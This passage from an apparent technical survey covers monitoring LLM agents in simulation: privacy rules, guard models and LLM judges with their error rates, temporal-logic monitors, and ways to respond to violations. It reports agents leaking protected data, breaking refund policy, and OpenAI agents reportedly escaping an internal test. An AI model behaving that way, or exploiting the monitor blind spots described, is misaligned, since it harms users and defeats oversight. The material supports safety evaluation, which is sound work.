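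Another difficulty is that agents produce new text from personal data. In the evacuation scenario of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, an agent writes a "sanitised" summary of a casualty's record that still identifies the patient. The original record is labelled as personal, but the summary has no label because it didn't exist when the data was labelled. The team's rule forbids releasing any unlabelled text that the agent derives from a labelled record if a content check finds identifiers in it.

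Their content check is only a list of keywords, so careful rewording would defeat it. Some check of this kind seems necessary, though. When the researchers removed it but supplied correct labels for all the existing records, three of the nine attacks in the evacuation scenario succeeded. In a smaller test with five attacks on a GDPR agent, correct labels alone were enough.

Summaries can also create information that none of the original texts contained. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant that processes two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. Its memory stores a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000. Searching that reply for either original figure would find nothing.

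Derived text also makes erasure harder. Many agents keep a long-term memory in which a language model turns conversations into short notes. In an experiment in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets verbatim into derived notes. Deleting the original conversation would leave those notes in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes defining deletion to include every later message derived from the deleted content. To apply this definition, the system has to record what each message was derived from.

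C-Trace's erasure rule could follow the same definition. After an erasure request, no later event could disclose the person's identifier or anything derived from their data. The "source" field in the twelve-field event format would link derived data to its origins. But one summary may depend on many conversations. *Forget the Lineage* reports that if each summary draws on more than a hundred messages, forgetting 1% of the messages erases 74.8% of the derived memories. For testing, the shop doesn't need to erase that much. It can use the links to find notes that might still contain the customer's data, then check their text.

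Commercial products have this problem too. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested what assistants revealed after a user deleted all saved memories. In one of two test conditions, ChatGPT still leaked 26.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. In the other condition, all five products listed leaked.

A simulator can easily miss such failures because it normally resets everything between runs. To find them, the shop would have to keep the agent's memory from one scenario to the next. It could have the agent serve one customer, process that customer's erasure request, and then serve someone with a similar problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also run each test request without memory. If the agent leaks only when it has its memory, and the leaked content matches something it retrieved, they attribute the violation to the memory.

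### A record within reach of a forbidden recipient

An agent can expose data without sending anything itself. Suppose the shop keeps customer records in a support folder, and the agent sets up automatic copying from that folder to one that belongs to an outside advertising firm. No records move at that moment, but the next synchronisation will send them all.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues have a rule for this. They represent storage locations as points in a network and open channels as one-way links between them. In simplified form, the rule is:

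□ ∀r. personal(r) ⇒ ∀l ∈ loc(r). ¬forbidden(l) ∧ ¬reaches(l, forbidden)

No copy of a personal record may be in a forbidden location, or in a location from which a chain of open channels leads to one. The monitor flags the call that opens the channel. If it flagged only the record's arrival, it would report the violation after the disclosure. A forbidden location may exist as long as no chain of open channels leads to it from a copy.

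A monitor can miss violations if it checks the rule only when a channel opens. In an early version of the team's system, an agent could open the channel before any personal record existed and then create the record without raising an alarm. The check also has to run whenever a record appears or moves.

This rule is also hard to write in the temporal logic used for R1. A formula can check whether one channel, or a chain of two or three, leads to a forbidden location. But the researchers show that no single formula covers chains of every length in networks of every size. For a small, fixed network, a developer could list all the paths in advance, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a new channel. The researchers' monitor instead runs a shortest-path search on the current network.

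A related rule requires permission for any action that brings a record closer to a recipient, and the permission must name both. This lets the agent open legitimate channels without gaining a general right to share. The rule works only if the simulator models the channels. If the shop's simulator treated folder synchronisation as a setting with no effect, the monitor wouldn't detect that anything had become reachable.

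### Whether a disclosure fits its setting

The rules so far have treated some recipients as permitted and others as forbidden, but in ordinary life, whether someone may receive information depends on the information and the relationship. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to their doctor but not to their employer. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The theory describes each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared.

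Formulas can express such norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that Barth and colleagues wrote norms from legislation in temporal logic, but their system needed the norms as an input. Knowing which norm applies to a particular message is harder. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) argue that no rule written in advance can be general enough for every combination of circumstances.

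*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) introduces 936 office tasks in simulated versions of eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, finds a sensitive background check and includes details from it in the update. Each task has a hidden contract that lists the protected facts and the people who must not receive them, and an LLM judge checks the agent's messages against it.

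The twelve agents completed 94–99% of the tasks, but they often leaked at least one protected fact. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Google's agent framework, leaked most often, in 94.4%. These rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked.

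On average, agents disclosed 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 17.1% of the credit card details. A general rule can forbid card numbers in messages but not all preferences, because a hotel needs to know that a guest wants a quiet room, while the guest's manager doesn't.

The contracts in AgentCIScope are fixed rules, so fixed rules can capture these norms one scenario at a time. But Guo and colleagues first removed the disputed cases, keeping a protected fact only if a language model, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, agreed each time that sharing it would be wrong. Goel and Gurevych warn that such judgements may also differ between cultures and organisations, so the shop should write its own lists rather than copy them from a benchmark.

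Goel and Gurevych come closer to testing a check that ignores the setting. They had a separate language model, given no information about the task, remove private content from three agents' messages. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. When they instead told the agents to name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person, leaks fell almost as much and the messages became more complete. The filter was a language model rather than a set of formulas, but a formula without information about the task would have the same handicap.

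*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports an even larger drop in task completion. Privacy-Checker, a system that enforces contextual-integrity policies, completed only 3% of its tasks. ToolMinimize, which rewrites tool calls to remove unnecessary data, completed all of them and exposed only slightly more data. A validation layer that only reports violations wouldn't stop the tasks, but rules as strict as Privacy-Checker's would probably give its developers an overwhelming number of false alarms.

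For a simulated run, the most practical approach is to attach the norms to the scenario. Staab and colleagues do this in PrivacyBench, where every sensitive fact f has a list A(f) of the people who may know it:

□ ∀f, p. discloses(f, p) ⇒ p ∈ A(f)

Their 986 scenarios each contain four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Six models completed 68.1–89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 13.0–52.9% of whole sequences. If its scenarios ended after one request, the shop would therefore learn little about whether its agent leaks data.

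Even a complete list of protected values doesn't cover what a recipient can infer. Suppose a customer has bought their partner a surprise present, and the partner calls the shop. If the agent replies that it can't discuss the order because it is a gift, it has revealed the surprise without disclosing any detail of the order. Staab and colleagues count such inferences as leaks. A program that searches for protected values won't find these leaks, so a person or an LLM judge has to consider what the recipient already knew.

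## Verdicts from programs and from language-model judges

Rules about what a text means, such as a rule against giving away a surprise present in a reply, need a reader as well as a program. The reader can be a person, a general-purpose LLM judge, or a guard model, which is a language model specially trained to label an agent's actions as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
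|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check or monitor | typed events and a precise rule | satisfied or violated, with the events responsible | microseconds per event | applies a bad rule exactly as written |
| Guard model | the user's request, the history, the next tool call | safe or unsafe, often with the type of risk | one run of a small model per call | flags far too much or far too little |
| LLM judge | a rule in plain words, part or all of the trace | a label and a reason | one or more runs of a large model per rule | misses faults spread over several turns, flags harmless behaviour |

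Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues report that program checks take very little time, so speed is rarely a reason to leave one out. Language-model judges are much slower, which matters most if the layer has to reach a verdict before a tool runs.

### Where program checks stop

A program can do little when the harm is in the text, as in the R-Judge records. The five general approval rules of Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. A flag adds little information, because 62% of the flagged records are unsafe, compared with 53% of all records.

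An agent that gives dangerous advice can make the same tool calls as one that gives good advice, so no rule that checks only the calls can distinguish them.

Some language models do much better than the five rules on R-Judge. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 91.8% for GPT-5.4 and 89.2% for its own guard model, while the rules would score 52%. The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, which were not written for R-Judge. The records also date from 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, language models that filter harmful text in chats, scored 48.4% and 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

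Program checks can also flag many harmless runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are routine, the same five rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. On the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of the successful attacks and 11.1% of the harmless runs. These errors come from the rules. The program that applies them gives the same verdict every time it checks the same trace, so a developer can correct a rule, rerun it on old traces and see exactly which verdicts change. This is harder with a language model, because its verdict on the same trace can vary between attempts.

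### Guard models

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a test of how well models label single tool calls before they run. The model receives the user's request, the history, the proposed call and any available tool descriptions, then labels the call safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers also trained a guard model, TS-Guard, which additionally reports whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack in the history.

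One part of the test has 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe. GPT-4o, used as a general judge, caught all 352, but its accuracy was only 55.7%, which works out to 540 false alarms among the 868 safe calls. TS-Guard, which had no AgentDojo runs in its training data, missed 37 unsafe calls and raised 64 false alarms. The researchers found that once an attacker's instruction appeared in the history, several models labelled harmless calls as unsafe too. GPT-4o is an old model, but this is a mistake to look for in any judge that reads the whole history.

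StepGuard's training data targets this problem. An automatic generator writes a run in which the agent takes an unsafe action, then rewrites the run from that point so that the agent refuses or finds a safe alternative. Both versions are identical until that point, so the model has to base its label on what the agent does next. The generator also writes harmless runs with the same tools, which discourages the model from flagging a tool just because of its name.

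Zheng, Li and colleagues compared StepGuard with other models on calls from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which users make harmful requests. The table shows the share of calls each model labelled correctly.

| Model | AgentDojo calls | AgentHarm calls |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.0% | 82.2% |

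StepGuard was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 on both sets and, with only 4 billion parameters, should be much cheaper to run. Llama Guard 3 did best on AgentHarm, probably because the user's request there often reveals the danger, and chat filters are trained to recognise harmful requests. In AgentDojo the danger comes from text in a tool result.

Overall accuracy can hide a strong tendency to err in one direction. Zheng, Li and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for safe and unsafe actions:

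| Model | Safe actions labelled correctly | Unsafe actions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, with no guard training | 98.9% | 22.2% |

AgentDoG would flag nearly three quarters of an agent's harmless actions. TS-Guard has a much lower rate of false alarms, but if its errors were independent, 44% of harmless runs with ten calls would still contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same runs.

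To even out StepGuard's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, the researchers gave extra weight during training to whichever class the model was labelling less accurately. The final version labelled 78.4% of safe cases and 86.4% of unsafe cases correctly, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 13 points using the ordinary version of the same training method.

A guard model learns to recognize danger in general, not violations of the shop's rules. StepGuard's input has no place for a company's policy, and the refund at e4 looks like normal customer service, so StepGuard would be unlikely to flag it. Guard models are more useful for dangers that nobody has written a rule about. After training on only two sources of risk, StepGuard correctly labelled 74.9% of cases involving six other sources, compared with 76.8% after training on all eight.

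### Violations that judges over-report

An LLM judge can read the shop's rules, which makes it more flexible than a guard model, but its verdicts can be badly wrong. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to play customers who lead a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. For the other four, an LLM judge received the rule, part of the conversation and evidence from the tools, then answered "violation" or "no violation" with a one-sentence reason.

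Two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judge's cases by hand. They disagreed on only one case, which leaves 207 for comparison:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The language-model judge marked 77% of the cases as violations, while people marked 20%. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, so only 24% of its flags were correct. It agreed with people in 39.6% of cases. A program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with them in 80%, so agreement can be misleading when violations are rare.

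The share of correct flags varied widely between the four rules:

| Rule | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|
| Mention premium options when available | 65% |
| Never reveal internal pricing codes | 18% |
| Suggest a round trip when appropriate | 12% |
| Get confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |

The last rule is the most serious of the four. The agent can break it only by making a call that creates, changes or cancels a booking, and this agent almost never made one. A program that checked for such a call first would have removed nearly all of these cases before the judge saw them. The round-trip rule is difficult because it applies only "when appropriate", so the judge has to decide after every reply whether the agent should have made the suggestion by then.

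The judge's errors also affected the training, because Mishra and colleagues used its verdicts as part of the reward for the simulated customer. With one training method, the judge's flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a program check confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had become better at producing conversations that misled the judge. When the researchers rescored their results with program checks for all 20 rules, the best simulated customers had exposed violations of 11 rules, down from 12. The programs look for particular wording in some cases, so they may miss violations that the judge would have caught.

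Other judges have done much better. Cao and colleagues, for example, agreed with about 94% or more of their judge's flags on successful airline runs. The judges, rules and agents all differed, so it isn't clear why the results were so different from PROBE's. A developer can't assume that either figure applies to a new judge. Developers can correct the overall violation rate for known judge errors, but this doesn't show which flags are wrong.

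### Violations that judges miss

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the opposite problem in an agent that their company had deployed to take food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. For the study, a program generated conversations with five to nine customer messages in English or Mandarin, covering 34 kinds of situation. An LLM judge scored each conversation for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone of voice and personalising the service, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, which the paper calls the gate, determined whether the conversation passed or failed.

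People then read the full conversations and tool calls. In the first batch they found nine recurring problems. The automated system had caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the true catch rate could be from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the gate reported no failures. The "one in five" in the title comes from a rough estimate of 18% across batches.

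These numbers describe the whole system, and the judge was only partly responsible for them. The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations in one set. A keyword search classified 114 of those notes as about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. The judge had no score for either, so in 113 of the 114 cases the fault was recorded as a problem with the brand's tone of voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the gate didn't use the judge's output. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed test condition.

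Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its findings. This is probably true of some notes, but they didn't compare each note with a human verdict. In a separate blind check of 80 conversations, one person found defects in 15 (19%) and another in 9 (11%). The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. Unless the two samples were very different, many of those notes were probably false alarms, as in PROBE.

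Some of the misses seem to come from the judge. Zhang and colleagues rate its ability to catch each kind of fault by how much of the conversation it has to compare. It has a moderate chance of catching an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, because a single message reveals the fault. It is worse at detecting an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. It almost never detects that the agent has lost track of which offer "confirm my order" refers to when the offer was made several messages earlier. In one of their scenarios, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway, so the judge has to compare the allergy with drinks the customer chose earlier.

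A judge can also miss violations for other reasons. GPT-4o caught only 60% of the calls labelled unsafe or controversial in the part of TS-Bench taken from Agent Security Bench, where the danger is sometimes in a tool's description. The same model flagged more than half of the safe AgentDojo calls, so a judge can be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge a list of what changed between messages, such as the cart before and after, and adding categories for the faults it currently can't record. They haven't tested either change. For the shop, a program could list each refund, email and consent decision in order, so the judge wouldn't have to reconstruct them from the conversation. The results come from one agent, and the scenarios deliberately included many situations that span several messages, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied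 elsewhere.

### Decoys and repeated judging

A developer can test a judge for false alarms by including successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the first mistake in runs by a coding agent, or to answer that there was none. They hid ten successful runs among the failed ones. They also ran each judge three times on 20 runs to see whether it gave the same answer.

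| Judge | Decoys flagged | Same answer in all three passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

The newer judges were more consistent but flagged more of the successful runs. Under the same conditions, a human engineer flagged one decoy and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none. The test is small and doesn't involve explicit rules. Some of the flags may also have been correct, since a successful run can contain a real mistake, such as a skipped check that happened not to matter. But the judges' labels on failed runs also call for caution. The researchers restarted the agent just before and just after each of 95 steps that judges had labelled as the first mistake. For 64 of those steps, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

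Repeating a judgement helps only if the errors vary between repetitions. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for checking and correcting agents in which a language model assesses each group of rules. If the model finds a possible violation, the system repeats the assessment twice and reports the violation only if all three assessments agree. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 20% of compliant runs. If its errors were independent, requiring three agreeing verdicts would reduce false alarms to 0.8% of compliant runs, but also the share of violations caught to 73%. If the judge made the same mistakes every time, both rates would stay the same.

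The evidence suggests that judges repeat many of their mistakes. PROBE's judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time on repeated calls, even though most of its flags were wrong. AgentDoG mislabelled 73.5% of safe actions, but its label for a safe action flipped only 6.3% of the time. Repeated calls can help identify borderline cases for a person to review, but they can't reveal a consistent bias.

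Using several models may help more if they aren't too similar. The two GPT-6 judges chose the same answer in 52 of 57 runs, so using both adds little. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed in only 21. The developer still needs some human-labeled runs, because low agreement doesn't show which judge is right.

### Dividing the work

Since programs are cheap to run and consistent, it makes sense to use them for every check they can perform and keep the judge for the rest. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure eleven kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents. Programs detect invalid code and unwanted changes to functions. They also compare the files before and after the run to find any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. An LLM judge reads the logs to decide whether the agent read the right files, altered its computing environment unnecessarily,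 wasted resources or failed to complete the task.

The division isn't perfect, because running a program can change a text file without the agent intending it. The researchers inspected those cases by hand. Their most striking result, that agents failed to read the necessary files correctly in up to 98.5% of cases, depends on the accuracy of the language-model judge.

Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues follow the same order in an example system that processes invoices. Programs first check that each value came from the correct source and that the agent didn't skip a required step. A language model then sorts the rules in the company's rule book into groups, which the system reuses until the book changes. For each assessment, the judge receives only the relevant part of the book. Simple checks, such as comparing a value with a permitted list, share one call to the model, while each more subjective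 question gets its own. Most compliant cases need one call per group of rules, because the system repeats an assessment only after finding a possible violation.

For the shop, the program checks should also determine whether to call the judge. If the agent sent no email, there is nothing to assess under R2. If the customer had consented to marketing, R2 is satisfied regardless of the email's content. The judge is needed only when the agent sent an email without recorded consent and the trace doesn't show whether it was an advertisement.

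### Combining verdicts with four values

The layer then has to combine verdicts that aren't equally certain. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use four values, which they order from least to most serious:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

"Presumably" means that the verdict depends on a heuristic, a method that can be wrong even when its input is correct. The heuristic here is a keyword search, and an LLM judge would also be a heuristic. A heuristic can produce only the two middle values, so it cannot establish a definite violation by itself. The combined verdict is the most serious of the individual verdicts.

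Suppose the shop checks its run after e7. Its send_email tool sends both receipts and advertisements, so a judge has to read the email at e6.

| Rule | Program's finding | Judge's finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | no date for order 1182 before the refund | not needed | violated |
| R2 | an email and no recorded consent | the email is an advertisement | presumably violated |
| R3 | a message to the customer after the refund | the message describes the refund correctly | presumably satisfied |

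The most serious verdict is "violated", so this is the verdict for the run. Now suppose the agent had read the date and the order was 12 days old. R1 would be satisfied, and the calculation would be:

max(satisfied, presumably violated, presumably satisfied) = presumably violated

The developer can choose what happens next. Under one setting, the layer refuses only calls that definitely violate a rule, and a person would read the email. Under a strict setting, the layer would refuse the call. Sending the case to a person seems better for reports on simulated runs, because no real customer is at risk during the review. With a judge as inaccurate as PROBE's, the strict setting would mostly produce false alarms.

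Missing consent doesn't violate R2 by itself, or every receipt sent to a customer without marketing consent would break the rule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues deal with this by attaching conditions to a rule. If a condition is false, the rule doesn't apply and its verdict is "satisfied", so adding a condition can remove a violation but never create one. For example, one of their rules about medical aircraft applies only once the aircraft has crossed the front line.

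In their scheme, each condition is either true or false. Whether an email is an advertisement is less certain, so the shop also needs a convention that if a heuristic determines that a rule applies, the verdict can be no stronger than "presumably violated". If marketing emails had a separate tool, the program could recognise the advertisement from the tool call and report R2 as definitely violated without a judge.

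Right after the refund at e5, the agent hasn't told the customer but still has time to do so. R3 is not yet settled at that point because the run hasn't finished, not because the evidence is weak. The logic from which the researchers took their four values used "presumably" for this kind of uncertainty about future events. The researchers could give the word a new meaning because all their rules concern the past or the present. The shop would have to record separately whether a rule is settled and how reliable the evidence is.

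The combined verdict also omits information. If the agent has definitely broken R1, the result is "violated" whether or not it also broke R2, so the layer should keep the verdict for each rule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues record which checks led to each decision. The four values don't include a probability either, so a judge whose flags are correct 24% of the time and one whose flags are correct 94% of the time both produce "presumably violated". The shop should therefore label a sample of its own runs by hand, measure how often its judge is right about each rule, and store that figure with the verdict.

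## Flagging a violation before the run ends

A validation layer that sits between the agent and its tools can check each event as it arrives and flag the shop's refund at e4, before the simulated money moves. The layer then has to evaluate an incomplete trace, and the developer has to decide what happens to the run after a flag.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, judge an unfinished trace by considering everything that could still follow it. Each possible future is a continuation of the trace, and a rule receives one of three verdicts:

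- **Violated:** every continuation breaks the rule.
- **Satisfied:** no continuation breaks the rule.
- **Unsettled:** some continuations break the rule and others don't.

Their example is a rule that a program must do nothing dangerous before it calls its start-up function. If something dangerous happens first, the rule is violated, whatever the program does next. If the start-up call comes first, the rule is permanently satisfied. Until either happens, the rule is unsettled. They argue that allowing only two verdicts, satisfied and violated, would mislead a tester, who needs to know whether the program could still break the rule.

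The table applies this to the shop's run, with the marketing label on e6 treated as correct and R3 applied only to the refund of order 1182.

| Trace so far | R1 (read the date first) | R2 (consent before marketing) | R3 (tell the customer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 to e3 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| e1 to e4 | violated | unsettled | unsettled |
| e1 to e5 | violated | unsettled | unsettled |
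| e1 to e6 | violated | violated | unsettled |
| e1 to e7 | violated | violated | satisfied |

After e3 the agent could still read the order's date and comply with R1. At e4 it violates R1 by making the refund without having read the date, and nothing it reads later can change what it knew when it paid. It likewise violates R2 at e6, because consent that arrives after the advertisement doesn't count. R3 remains undecided from the refund until e7, when the agent tells the customer.

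A careful agent would leave R1 unsettled for much longer. Even after it reads the date and makes a correct refund, it could refund a second order without checking. R1 becomes satisfied only when the run is over and no more refunds are possible.

"Unsettled" therefore covers both the careful agent, which has done nothing wrong so far, and an agent that has just made a refund and still has to message the customer. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split this verdict into "possibly conforming" and "possibly violating". A simple way to choose is to ask what the verdict would be if the run ended now. Between e5 and e7, R3's verdict would be "possibly violating", which is more useful than "unsettled" to a developer watching the run.

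Bauer and colleagues translate each rule in advance into a small state machine, because a monitor can't examine the infinitely many continuations one by one. Each state has one of the three verdicts, so the monitor only has to follow one arrow per event. Their rules have no variables for things like order numbers, so the shop would need a separate copy of the machine for each order.

Another common method, formula progression, rewrites the rule after each event into whatever the agent still has to do. After e5, R3 becomes "tell the customer about order 1182", and after e7 nothing remains to be done. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves that this method is correct for a three-verdict logic of the same kind.

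The state machine reports a violation at the earliest event that makes one unavoidable, which can be before a person would notice. Suppose the shop can confirm refunds only by email, and the customer asks for their data to be erased right after e5. R3 now requires an email that the erasure rule forbids. Each rule by itself could still be kept or broken, but every continuation breaks one of them. A monitor that checks the two as one combined rule reports the problem immediately, while two separate monitors report nothing until the agent breaks a rule. The early report helps the developer see that the fault is in the shop's rules.

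### Duties that only the end of the run can settle

R1 and R2 specify what must happen before an action. By the time the action happens, the trace contains all the relevant evidence, so the monitor can decide at once whether the action was allowed. Kahani and colleagues rely on this in C-Trace, their monitor for privacy rules, where no later event can undo a violation.

Some rules about the future can be turned into rules about the past. The erasure rule forbids any disclosure after a request:

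□ (erasure(s) ⇒ □ ¬mentions(s))

Here s is the person who asked for erasure. Kahani and colleagues rewrite the rule as a pattern that the monitor can look for at each event:

mentions(s) ∧ ◆ erasure(s)

This pattern matches when the agent mentions the person after the request was made. On 400 generated traces, C-Trace and the independent monitor MonPoly reported the same violations at the same events.

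The same trick doesn't work for R3, because R3 requires the agent to do something. With ◇ for "now or at some later point", the rule is:

□ ∀o. refund(o) ⇒ ◇ told_customer(o)

If a run could go on forever, no finite trace would ever establish a violation of R3, because however long the agent has been silent, its next event could be the message. The trace therefore needs an event that only the simulator can supply, a declaration that the run is over. After that event, the agent can no longer send the message, so an outstanding duty becomes a violation.

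The simulator should also record why the run ended. If the agent said it had finished but never told the customer, it clearly violated R3. If a tool server crashed or the validation layer stopped the run, the agent might have been about to send the message, so R3 should stay unsettled. The verdict is less clear when the run hits a step limit. The shop could reasonably count a missed message as a violation if the agent had plenty of steps, but it should choose this convention before running the tests.

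A deadline lets the monitor determine sooner whether the agent has broken the rule. If the agent must tell the customer within five events of the refund, the monitor can report a violation at the fifth event if the agent hasn't done so. Duties without deadlines make the layer more complicated. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues left them out of their evacuation study, so their system can't express a rule that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility.

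### Four responses to a violation

Once the monitor has flagged e4, the layer can log the violation and let the run continue, warn the agent, block the call or stop the run. This choice affects what the rest of the run tests.

| Response | What happens at e4 | What the rest of the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | The refund goes through, and the agent learns nothing about the flag. | the agent by itself |
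| Warn | The refund goes through, and the agent receives a message that it skipped the date. | the agent after a correction |
| Block | The refund doesn't go through, and the agent receives the reason. | the agent and the layer together |
| Stop | The run ends. | nothing |

Logging gives the developer the most information about the agent. In the shop's run, it reveals both the unchecked refund and the marketing email. But after the first violation, the simulated shop is in a state that a compliant agent would never have produced. An agent that tries to reverse a bad refund may break a second rule only because it broke the first, so the first violation in a run is the easiest to interpret.

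Stopping a run hides everything the agent would have done later. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent would break R1 in 60 and, independently, break R2 in 50. If the layer stops every run at an R1 violation, only 40 runs reach the marketing step, and about 20 of them show an R2 violation. The reported R2 violation rate would be 20%, when the true rate is 50%. Dividing by the 40 runs that reached the marketing step would correct the rate in this example, but not in a case where agents that break one rule are more likely to break another.

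Stopping a run early still makes sense when the run is expensive and has already failed. Stopping is essential if the agent might reach real systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped an internal test.

A warning can change the agent's later behaviour. An agent that has just read "you didn't check the date" may become more careful in general and skip the marketing email. The developer would then see one violation instead of two and might conclude that the agent follows R2. The warning also reveals to the agent that something is checking its work.

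Blocking has a larger effect because it changes the simulated world as well as the conversation. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) using Agent-C, a system that checks each proposed tool call with a logic solver. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another one. It can return to the exact word or argument that caused the problem when the model is open, but it must request the whole call again from commercial models.

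In one retail task, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used to pay for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal, although its instructions included the policy forbidding this. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Across the retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both of which are now old models. The share of tasks completed while following the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, a test run only with Agent-C switched on would not show the model's attempts to break the rules.

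A checker that can block an agent's actions needs two records. C-Trace keeps an audit trace, which contains every event and its verdict, and an accepted trace, which leaves out blocked events. The developer should count attempted violations in the audit trace. Later checks should use the accepted trace, because a refund that never happened shouldn't oblige the agent to tell the customer about it. C-Trace can also remove unnecessary data from a call and check the call again, which is milder than blocking it.

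Common software doesn't always default to the most informative setting. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a library of checks that blocks execution by default when it finds a violation. A developer who wants to log the violation and continue has to turn off blocking. According to OpenAI, a check attached to a tool in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can reject the call with a message or halt the run.

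A sensible plan for the shop is to run every scenario first while only logging violations, which measures how the agent behaves without intervention. It can then repeat the scenarios with the response to violations that it will use with real customers. With enough repetitions to average out the agent's normal variation, the difference between the two sets of runs shows how the agent reacts to being refused.

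### Trying a call on a copy of the simulated world

Some violations are hard to recognise from a call's arguments. For example, the call that links the shop's support folder to an advertising firm's folder contains only two folder names.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues deal with this by trying out each call before it counts. The layer uses its model of the simulated world and follows four steps for each call:

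1. The agent requests a call.
2. The layer applies the call's effects to a shadow copy of the world model.
3. The monitors check the rules against the copy.
4. If the rules allow the call, the layer commits the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tells the agent why.

In the folder example, the copy contains the new link, so the monitor can detect that the advertising firm would be able to access customer records. The simulated world the agent works in never contains the link. The shop could use the same method to check a rule that a customer's loyalty balance may not fall below zero, because the copy would show the balance after the refund.

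A trial on the copy won't reveal a side effect that the simulator doesn't model. A tool that behaves randomly, such as a simulated payment service that fails one time in twenty, could give different results in the trial and the real call, so the layer should keep the result it checked. A trial also can't show how the customer will respond to a message.

A simulator that can save its full state at e4 can also continue the run from that point twice, once with the refund and once without, which is impossible with a real shop. The developer then sees what the agent does after the refund and how it handles a refusal.

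### What happened when the layer refused calls

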